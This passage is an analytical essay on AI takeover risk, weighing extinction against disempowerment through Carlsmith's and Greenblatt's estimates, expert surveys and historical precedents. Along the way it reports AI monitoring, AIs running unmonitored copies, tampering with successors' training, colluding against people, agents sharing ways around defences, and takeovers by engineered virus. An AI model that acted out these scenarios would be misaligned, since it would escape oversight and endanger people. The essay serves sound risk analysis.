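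Misalignment might also stay mild, as in Thorstad's example of an AI that slightly overvalues green tea, or developers might correct it before it becomes dangerous. Anthropic's September figures give some idea of what correction involves. In August, an automatic monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than a billion actions taken by the company's agents. Another system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and about 50 of those reach a human reviewer. This is much better than no monitoring, but most of the checking still depends on AI.

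Using AIs to check other AIs is a problem if the checkers have the same faults. Greenblatt worries that once AI does most of a company's work, it could run copies of itself that nobody monitors, and tamper with the training of its successors so that they share its goals. Anthropic similarly warns that when AI builds its own successors, rare misalignments might compound, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them" (quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*).

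Whether faults build up depends on how well each generation of AI corrects them. If each fault in one generation leads on average to 0.8 faults in the next, only about a tenth as many remain after ten generations. If it leads to 1.2, there are about six times as many. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth.

Kraus is fairly hopeful that developers could use each generation of AI to make the next one safer. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that methods that worked on an AI weak enough to test safely might fail on one that could kill everyone. As Kraus points out, this assumes a sharp break between the two. A takeoff would make a break more likely, because the AI that developers had tested would soon be much weaker than the one they were using.

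Correction also depends on developers noticing in time. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for risks of this kind.

### Rivals that get in the way

An AI that tried to take over might have to defeat other AIs as well as people. Kraus suggests that billions of highly competent AI agents could exist before the first superintelligence. Many would have goals that a takeover would thwart, so they would have their own reasons to report or resist it.

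A balance among AIs protects best against a takeover when no AI is far ahead. If the leading AI's ability doubles every year, a rival three months behind is only about 16% weaker. If it doubles every month, the same rival has only an eighth of the leader's ability. The argument that such a balance would prevent a takeover therefore depends partly on there being no rapid takeoff.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect the AIs to cooperate with one another against us, since people would not know how to keep any of them on the human side. Kraus answers that imperfect alignment might be enough to prevent this. If a plot needs 20 AIs and each has an independent 5% chance of exposing it, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. However, if all 20 are copies of one model, they may all make the same choice, and the chance could be as low as 5%. The agents that shared ways round Epoch AI's defences were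 all running the same model, so having many agents does not guarantee many independent judgments.

A balance among AIs can also leave people with nothing. If a dozen misaligned AIs hold all the power and keep one another in check, they have taken over jointly, even though no single AI has won. The balance protects human control only if some of the powerful AIs are on the human side, or if people keep enough power of their own to matter to the AIs. In the second case, people might keep their place through trade or law, as in the bargains between humans and moderately powerful AIs.

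### Attempts that fail

A misaligned AI might try to take over too early and fail, perhaps because it expected its developers to replace it if it waited. Greenblatt adds that it might expect rapid progress in safety research, or an agreement among governments that would make a later attempt harder.

People would probably respond forcefully to a failed takeover attempt. They might shut down the models involved, restrict advanced chips or stop training stronger systems. This would make a second attempt much less likely to succeed. OpenAI's two-week pause after the Hugging Face break-in is a poor guide to what governments would do after a real attack, because nobody died and the models weren't trying to seize power.

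Yudkowsky and Soares expect less, because they think humanity responds badly to shocks. In their story about Sable, nobody suspects that an AI released the virus. Kraus finds this implausible in a world where AI is already that capable, and calls their view of human nature a sweeping claim that would take a book to assess. He seems right that people would at least consider AI a suspect. Agreeing on a response would be harder, particularly if hospitals and food suppliers relied on the same model.

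The first attempts may also come from the least dangerous AIs. The commenter who criticised Cohen and Hutter notes that agents willing to keep taking big risks usually lose everything before they get far. An AI that repeatedly staked all it had on a 60% chance of doubling it would gain on average with each bet, but its chance of having anything left after ten bets would be about 0.6%. The AIs that remained would be more careful, so defeating several reckless ones would not prove that people could defeat a patient one.

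A failed takeover attempt could still be terrible. In Greenblatt's scenario, the AI kills most of humanity first and only then finds out whether it can keep its machines running. If it can't repair its power stations, it falls into ruin along with much of human civilisation. A low chance of *successful* takeover is therefore much less reassuring if AIs would try and fail than if they would never try.

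### Losing control without an attack

People could also lose control without any AI attacking them. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government that treats everyone badly risks strikes and desertion. If AI does the work more cheaply, institutions need people less, and people lose much of their influence over them.

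Suppose two shipping companies compete for the same customers. One gradually lets AI set its prices, choose its routes and plan its strategy. The other keeps human managers, who take days to make decisions that AI makes in seconds. The second company loses business until it copies its rival or closes. Its managers may see where this is leading but be unable to hold out. Countries face similar pressure when their rivals give AI more control over armies and industries.

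When people lose influence in one area, they can find it harder to keep influence elsewhere. A company with few employees can still spend its profits on lobbying for rules that favour AI. A government that gets most of its revenue from such companies has less reason to listen to voters. Some oil states already work rather like this, since their rulers get their money from oil and depend less on taxing their citizens.

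One objection is that people would still own the companies and could vote to share the profits. That would help while courts and governments enforced their rights, but those institutions might also run on AI by then. In the discussion of Cohen and Hutter's paper, a reader compares humanity with people born before 1960, who control a shrinking share of the world's resources but are not in great danger from the young. The commenter replies that the young could still vote to cut medical spending or tax older people's savings. The comparison is comforting mainly because the young often love their parents and expect to grow old themselves, and AIs might have no similar reason to look after us.

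Slow adoption is a better objection. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, people will have decades to decide what AI may not do. But competition can displace people slowly too, so they would have to keep to those decisions even when competitors did not, which may require agreements between countries.

Humans could gradually lose power even if every AI did exactly what its users asked. That would be disempowerment without an AI takeover. If the AIs had unintended goals and ended up with all the power, it would be less clear whether this counted as a takeover, because people would have agreed to most of the steps without ever wanting the result.

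Gradual disempowerment doesn't depend on any of the six premises of the self-defence argument, so people could lose control even if AIs never treated them as a threat. If anything, gradual disempowerment weakens an AI's motive to attack. A misaligned AI that expected to gain power peacefully would be foolish to risk a war for it, and once people couldn't switch it off without cutting off their own food and electricity, it would have little to fear from them.

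## From a range of outcomes to a risk estimate

A misaligned AI might kill everyone, take control but leave survivors, or never gain the power to do either. Listing three outcomes doesn't give each a one-in-three chance, because the number depends on what the list's author thought of and how they divided it. If the author splits extinction into death by virus, heat or hunger, the list has five outcomes, and three of them are extinction. Treating all five as equally likely would raise the chance of extinction from one-third to three-fifths, although nobody has learned anything new about AI.

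Extinction and coexistence shouldn't be given equal odds like the faces of a die, because they aren't alike in every way that affects which one happens. A better method uses conditional probabilities, which give the chance of one thing if another has already happened. For example, the chance of extinction through a takeover is the chance of a takeover multiplied by the chance that a takeover would cause extinction. Each number still needs an argument to support it, but it is clear what the argument has to be about.

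### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, built a chain of this kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He asked how likely power-seeking AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070.

| Premise | Chance, if the earlier premises hold |
|---|---|
| Developers can build, at a reasonable price, AI that plans, understands power and beats the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% |
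| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Building a safe version is much harder than building one that would seek power but still looks attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product falls to 52% after two premises, 21% after three, 14% after four, 5.4% after five and 5.1% after all six. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't quite fit the premises. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

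He didn't claim much precision. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the answer ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. Raising each of the first five premises by ten percentage points, which few people could confidently dispute, more than doubles the answer, to 12%. The probability he gave the first premise also allows for the chance that such AI doesn't arrive by 2070, so anyone who now considers its arrival certain would get about 8% from the other five.

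The chain measures loss of power, not deaths, so Carlsmith's 5% includes both futures in which AI rules over eight billion healthy people and futures in which everybody is dead.

### Do long chains push estimates too low?

Soares argues in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that Carlsmith's method produces numbers that are much too low. He says people who want to seem reasonable tend to give each step a middling probability, so the product depends mostly on the number of steps. At 50% per step, three steps give 12.5% and six give 1.6%, with Carlsmith's 5% between the two. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. A well-known example is the forecaster Nate Silver's argument that Donald Trump, who went on to win the 2016 Republican nomination, was very unlikely to do so because he would have to get through several stages.

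Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is correct, but people make mistakes when they don't update each probability on the earlier steps having happened. For example, there might be an even chance that AI safety is a hard problem, in which case each of five steps towards disaster has a 90% chance of happening, and an even chance that it is easy, in which case each has a 30% chance. Each step viewed separately has a 60% chance, and multiplying five of those gives 8%, but the true answer is 30%. Once the first step has happened, the problem is probably hard, which makes the later steps more likely. Given the steps before it, the second step has a 75% chance, the third 84%, and the fifth 89%.

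Carlsmith accepted part of this criticism. Soares doubted that an AI able to do a trillion dollars of damage would often stop short of killing everyone, and Carlsmith said he had been thinking of revising his fifth premise because the two events might be more closely linked than he had estimated. But he maintained that some arguments do need many things to go right, and that it is fair to multiply many probabilities when assessing them. An example is the prediction that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you.

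Soares added that survival, too, can require several conditions to hold. For example, humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research community. If the probabilities of these conditions are 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is only 22.5%. Carlsmith replied that people might survive without all three. *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* raises the related concern that Carlsmith asks whether people avoid a catastrophe when he should ask whether they reach a state in which one is extremely unlikely.

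The dispute came up again after the publication of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog split the argument into five stages and gave these chances of escaping disaster:

- 10% that nobody ever builds superintelligent agents;
- 70% that ordinary training makes them safe;
- 70% that better methods work if ordinary training fails;
- 60% that a near miss leads people to shut the systems down;
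- 20% that the AI can't defeat humanity anyway.

The chance that all five fail is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 2.6%, which covers both extinction and radical disempowerment. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, objected that the stages leave out other routes to disaster, such as gradual disempowerment or one rogue system among many safe ones. He also showed that the fallacy can just as easily exaggerate a risk. If people must survive superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, and a 99% chance of surviving any one year seems a modest guess, their chance of dying within the century is 63%.

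Bentham's Bulldog says he updated on the earlier stages. But he gives better methods the same 70% chance of working that he gave ordinary training, even though the failure of ordinary training would be evidence that the problem is hard. If that second 70% fell to 40%, his risk estimate would double to 5.2%.

Still, the length of the chain explains little of the gap between optimists and pessimists. Carlsmith also tried a version with only three premises and got about 5% again, though he had adjusted the numbers to make the two versions agree. Soares put his own numbers into both versions and got 77% with three premises and 69% with six. That eight-point difference is much smaller than the gap between his estimates and Carlsmith's. The two mainly disagree about how hard it is to make AI safe, how soon it will arrive, and how well governments would respond to a warning.

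### How many people a takeover would kill

Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research begin roughly where Carlsmith's chain ends. Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs take over, there is a 25% chance of literal extinction, and about half of the people now alive die "in expectation", meaning on average across possible takeovers that range from killing almost nobody to killing everybody.

Industrial expansion is the biggest cause of extinction in his model. He thinks it would kill everyone if AIs had no motive to prevent this. He gives an 85% chance that they have at least a slight motive, either because they care or because someone else rewards them for it, and a 20% chance that a slight motive isn't enough. The chance that a slight motive exists and is enough is therefore 0.85 × 0.8 = 68%, or about 70%. He then makes two small adjustments, because some AIs might care much more and some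 might not want rapid growth. He ends up with a 25% chance that expansion kills a high share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

One of the other two causes is that AIs might actively want to kill people, or to do something to them as bad as death. He gives this an 8% chance of causing many deaths and a 4% chance of causing extinction. The other is the takeover itself, because killing people might help the AIs win or keep power. If expansion doesn't cause extinction, he expects the takeover to kill about 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of killing everyone.

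Adding 15%, 4% and 5% gives 24%. This is slightly too high, because the 5% applies only to the 85% of cases in which expansion hasn't already caused extinction. Correcting for that gives about 23%. If the three causes are independent, the total is 1 − 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95 = 22.5%. Greenblatt rounds up to 25%.

For deaths, he assumes that about 35% of people die when some survive, which gives 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 = 51%. The 35% is consistent with his other figures, which imply that outside the extinction cases, expansion kills about 16% of people and the takeover about 21%. Hostility might add another 3%. If these causes act independently, 0.84 × 0.79 × 0.97 = 64% of people survive and 36% die, which differs from his 35% only because of rounding.

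The inputs are much less certain, above all the 85%. A reader of the notes who shared many of Greenblatt's intuitions put the chance that AIs would care even a little about humans at no more than 10–15%. At 12%, AIs would have a slight motive to spare humans, and that motive would work, in only about 10% of takeovers. Expansion would then kill most or all of humanity in roughly 90% of takeovers, before the small adjustments. Whether a takeover would probably leave survivors therefore depends largely on how likely AIs are to care slightly about humans.

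In a comment under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Greenblatt first gave a 50% chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people and, if it did, a two-thirds chance that it would kill everyone. Together these give a 33% chance that a takeover would cause extinction. He later edited the comment to put the chance of more than 99% dying closer to 20%. He describes the figures in the notes as guesses too.

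### Comparing estimates that start in different places

Another reader, responding to Greenblatt, gives a 29% chance that AI kills everyone or leaves only a tiny captive population, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. Greenblatt's 25% is numerically close to the 29%, but it assumes a takeover, whereas the 29% also takes into account futures without one.

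The reader says that expected deaths given a takeover are about 89%. That figure follows if every takeover kills at least 1% of people, which puts them all in the first two bands, and about half of people die in the middle band ((29 + 4) ÷ 37 = 89%). On that reading, 78% of takeovers end in extinction or something very close to it, about three times Greenblatt's figure. If 6 of the remaining 63 points were nearly bloodless takeovers, expected deaths would fall to 77%.

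The reader expects an extreme outcome partly because people would resist. If they saw the oceans heating up, they would fight, and the AI would then either lose or kill them all. That is plausible for an AI that people could still hurt, but a stronger one could disarm them before it built the factories. The reader also compares takeovers with airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, while about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. But the Black Death killed between a third and half of Europe's population, and an engineered virus is one of the more likely weapons in a takeover.

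Christiano thinks the chance that a takeover involves billions of deaths is closer to 50% than 99%. Greenblatt's 25% is for extinction, a much narrower outcome, and the two roughly agree.

Yudkowsky and Soares predict that everyone dies, assuming only that somebody builds superintelligence with anything like present methods. Their prediction includes the claims that the AI would be misaligned and would win, both of which Greenblatt takes as given. Harms adds that in their book they make a claim about the world without asking readers to be more than 90% sure of it. He thinks a non-expert would be making a mistake to become as pessimistic as they are after reading one short book. Yudkowsky and Soares call their conditional prediction "an easy call", but they don't say the same about whether anyone will build such an AI soon.

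### An example with a 10% chance of takeover

Calculating an overall risk from Greenblatt's model requires a probability of takeover. This example uses 10%, purely for illustration, and a world population of eight billion.

| Outcome | Chance | Contribution to expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover and extinction | 2.5% | 200 million |
| Takeover with survivors | 7.5% | 210 million |
| No takeover | 90% | Not included |

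The total is roughly 400 million expected deaths, which is an average across the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In this example, there is a 90% chance of no takeover and a small chance of a disaster that kills many times more than 400 million people. About half of the expected deaths come from takeovers that leave survivors, so an estimate that counted only the 2.5% chance of extinction would miss them.

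The table also leaves out failed takeovers. A 5% chance of a failed attempt that killed a tenth of humanity would add another 40 million expected deaths.

All these figures scale with the chance of takeover. At 2%, the model gives a 0.5% chance of extinction and about 80 million expected deaths. At 50%, it gives a 12.5% chance of extinction and about two billion expected deaths. Carlsmith's original estimate of a 5.4% chance of disempowerment by 2070 would imply about a 1.4% chance of extinction if "disempowerment" in his estimate meant the same thing as "takeover" in Greenblatt's, and the two are nearly the same.

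### What the surveys asked

People who work on AI safety often ask each other for their "P(doom)". A reader of Soares's post asked whether this meant the chance of misaligned AI, of everyone dying, or just of things going badly. Published estimates have the same ambiguity. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that the collapse of civilisation doesn't imply extinction, and that a probability is of little use without a time span.

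| Who answered | When | What counts | Time limit | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | October 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | None | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| People at a summit on existential risk | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| Forecasting tournament | Published 2023 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | About 3% |
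| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | September 2026 | Extinction | Ten years | Over 10% |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI | Reported 2026 | Extinction | None given | About 50% |
| Experts in a Delphi study | Late 2025 | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion lost or comparable harm, from misalignment | 2030 | 17%, or 9% with practical safeguards |

The largest survey is of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, October 2025) reports answers that 2,778 researchers gave two years earlier. One question asked for the probability of AI progress "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that 1,321 people answered that version. The middle 90% of their answers ranged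 from 0% to 70%. Half of them answered 5% or less, and a minority of very high answers pulled up the mean.

The organisers also asked two similar questions, one limited to the next hundred years. All three had medians of 5% or 10%, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. They separately asked about outcomes that were "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance. Headlines can easily mistake this share of respondents for the probability of disaster.

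When the results came out, news stories reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. But a researcher who expected AI to rule over healthy, well-fed humans could have answered 100% without expecting anyone to die. The survey doesn't show how much of the 5% was for extinction. Multiplying the 5% by Greenblatt's 25% would be wrong, because some respondents may have had only extinction in mind.

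Who is surveyed affects the estimate at least as much as how the question is worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked a Harvard audience nearly the same question and got a mean answer of 50.5% before the event. People who attend an event on AI risk are more likely to be worried about it. The same goes for the 59 people at the existential-risk summit, as a reader pointed out in a comment on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*. AI researchers are a less self-selected group, but Grace and colleagues acknowledge that skill at building AI doesn't make them good forecasters.

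Forecasting tournaments recruit people who are expected to forecast well, and usually ask only about extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of about 3% for extinction from AI this century, from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Kauk notes that estimates from the tournament's domain experts and its superforecasters, who have strong records on other questions, differed by about a factor of ten. The 3% figure is closer to the experts' estimate. A good record on questions about elections and wars, which resolve within months or a few years, is some evidence of good judgement, but no one has a record of forecasting human extinction.

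Saeri and colleagues ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The 272 participants considered 24 kinds of AI risk and gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments took no further precautions. Losses of $100 billion were enough to count as a catastrophe, less than the roughly $160 billion that Hurricane Katrina cost by Carlsmith's figures. The results sound far more alarming than the tournament's partly because this threshold is so low. The study is useful for comparing one AI risk with another, but it provides almost no information about the risk of extinction.

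The recent estimates by individuals are harder to dismiss as a matter of definition. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade at over 10%, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Spread evenly over time, Hubinger's figure is about 1% a year, and the tournament's 3% is about 0.04% a year. Hubinger and the tournament both counted only extinction, so the gap is a real disagreement. Some of it may reflect advances in AI since the tournament. Hubinger has also seen unreleased models, though working among people whose job is to worry about this risk may also influence his estimate.

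Other well-known estimates are vaguer, because they are not limited to extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the risk of things going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation as a whole at 10–25%. It also quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who in 2023 gave a 20% chance that AI "turns out catastrophic".

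Surveys would be more useful if they asked about death and control separately, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* did. A third of its respondents expected AI to be operating beyond human control within ten years, with no way to regain it, and 40% saw at least a 5% chance of AI causing a catastrophe that killed ten million people or more. People who work in national security clearly treat loss of control and mass death as different questions.

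Kauk put the AI researchers' survey question to 241 language models, whose median answer was 10%. The middle 90% of their answers ranged only from 3.5% to 15.8%. These answers are weak evidence about AI risk, because the models were probably trained on the surveys. Nearly a fifth of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters.

### Looking for precedents

Instead of building a chain, one can look for similar cases in the past and count how they turned out. The answer then depends heavily on which cases look similar:

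| Comparison class | Record | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Mammal species | They typically last about a million years | Roughly a 0.01% chance of extinction per century |
| Powerful new technologies | None has ended humanity | A low risk |
| Human species that lived alongside ours | All have disappeared | A very high risk |
| Peoples conquered by much stronger ones | Many suffered terrible losses, but most had survivors | Mass death is likelier than extinction |

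Even within one row, the count is rather arbitrary. A standard rule estimates the chance that something which hasn't happened in *n* tries will happen on the next one as 1 ÷ (*n* + 2). This gives about 8% if we count ten past technologies as momentous as AI, and 0.1% if we count a thousand inventions. The record is also biased towards survival, since nobody would be left to record a case in which humanity died out.

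None of these classes includes a technology that makes plans and might resist correction. No mammal or other human species built or trained the species that replaced it. Carlsmith also raises a broader doubt about his own argument, since detailed visions of the future usually turn out wrong. That is a good reason to lower a confident estimate, but it also applies to detailed visions in which everything goes well.

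Precedents are more useful for checking one step in the argument than for estimating the whole risk. The history of conquest, for example, is relevant to what happens after a takeover. After Europeans reached the Americas, the native population collapsed, mostly through disease, yet many peoples survived under foreign rule. This fits Greenblatt's view that mass death is more likely than extinction. But the conquerors needed the same air and food as the people they ruled, and often wanted their labour. An AI might need none of these, so the comparison probably makes survival look too likely.

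### Does the split between death and disempowerment matter?

People who disagree about existential risk seldom disagree about values. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, analysed interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast and found that guests differed mainly in what they expected to happen and what they thought would cause it. Both optimists and pessimists regard extinction as unacceptable. Values matter more in judging how much worse extinction is than permanent loss of control.

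Greenblatt thinks moderate differences in these estimates should change little. He would usually do the same things whether a takeover kills 25% or 90% of people on average, and whether extinction given takeover is 10% or 90% likely, because humanity would also lose most of its potential long-run future in a takeover. Christiano says much the same about his own estimate of the risk of billions of deaths, which he would find unacceptable at 10%, 50% or 90%. He cares a lot about what civilisation could become as well as whether people literally die.

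A practical argument also supports Greenblatt's side. The chance of a takeover is much more uncertain than the share of people it would kill. In Carlsmith's tests, switching between low and high assumptions changed his estimate by a factor of about 40. Raising the share of people killed from 25% to 90% increases expected deaths by less than a factor of four.

That doesn't settle the matter for someone who cares mainly about people alive today. About 60 million people die every year, and safe, advanced AI might one day prevent many of those deaths. Suppose it would prevent half, and that delaying it by a year would lower the chance of takeover by one percentage point. Then 30 million more people would die because of the delay. The lower risk of takeover would save 20 million lives in expectation if takeovers kill 25% of people on average, and 72 million if they kill 90%, so the delay is worthwhile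 only in the second case. Greenblatt chose those two percentages as examples of a difference that shouldn't matter much, but here it changes the decision.

With these made-up numbers, the break-even point happens to fall between his two percentages. If a year's delay lowered the chance of takeover by five points, the delay would be worth it in both cases. The comparison also counts only deaths. Somebody who cares only about people now alive might still hate for them to spend the rest of their lives under an AI's control, which would be a second reason to delay.

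The split has a clearer effect on which precautions to take. Greenblatt notes that some measures could reduce deaths without preventing a takeover in the long run. Defences against engineered pandemics are a likely example. With a 10% chance of takeover, lowering the average share killed from 51% to 41% would save 80 million lives in expectation, about as many as lowering the chance of takeover from 10% to 8%. Someone concerned about their children would value the two nearly equally, but for someone concerned with the next billion years, lowering the share killed achieves very little unless the survivors can regain control.

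Harms, who says he detests the "P(doom)" meme, points to another way a single risk estimate can be misleading. Bentham's Bulldog gave a possible worldwide ban as one reason his estimate was low. But if the risk is low only because people will probably act, the low estimate doesn't give them a reason not to act. A government deciding whether to impose a ban needs to know what the risk would be without it.

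### Whether to say that everyone dies

In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Shulman raised a concern with Soares about public communication. Yudkowsky had been telling podcast audiences that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. Shulman thinks most listeners care far more about their families' survival than about distant galaxies, so he worried that a speaker with the opposite priorities might keep repeating the claim because it is frightening and therefore useful, without properly checking it. He said that climate activists, similarly, shouldn't claim that missing the next emissions target will soon kill 100% of humans.

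Soares rejected the charge. He said every plausible future he knew of for humanity after such a takeover involved something he would call death, in the ordinary sense of bodies burning. He agreed that he shouldn't say "humanity will die" if he expected people to live on in confinement, but he didn't expect that. He also doubted that most people, on reflection, would care mainly about themselves and their families.

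This is a good defence against the accusation of dishonesty, since Soares was saying what he believed, but it does less to justify his confidence. As Shulman complained, Soares had given little thought to whether an AI would spare people, because his own priorities lay elsewhere, even though the answer matters a great deal to the audience. "Everyone dies" also leaves out the argument that AI won't care about people at all, though Soares did say that the full case needs this argument and that his post covered only an AI that is wholly indifferent to people.

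Some people take the slogan as settled. One reader of the thread was surprised that some people there doubted misaligned AI would kill everyone. The reader had assumed that nearly everybody in the field put the chance above 90%.

Replacing the slogan with "Extinction is only 25% likely" can also mislead people, because it may sound reassuring. In Greenblatt's model, a person alive at the time of a takeover has roughly an even chance of being killed. Survivors would have no power over what happened to them next. A warning could include both points without claiming that everyone will die.
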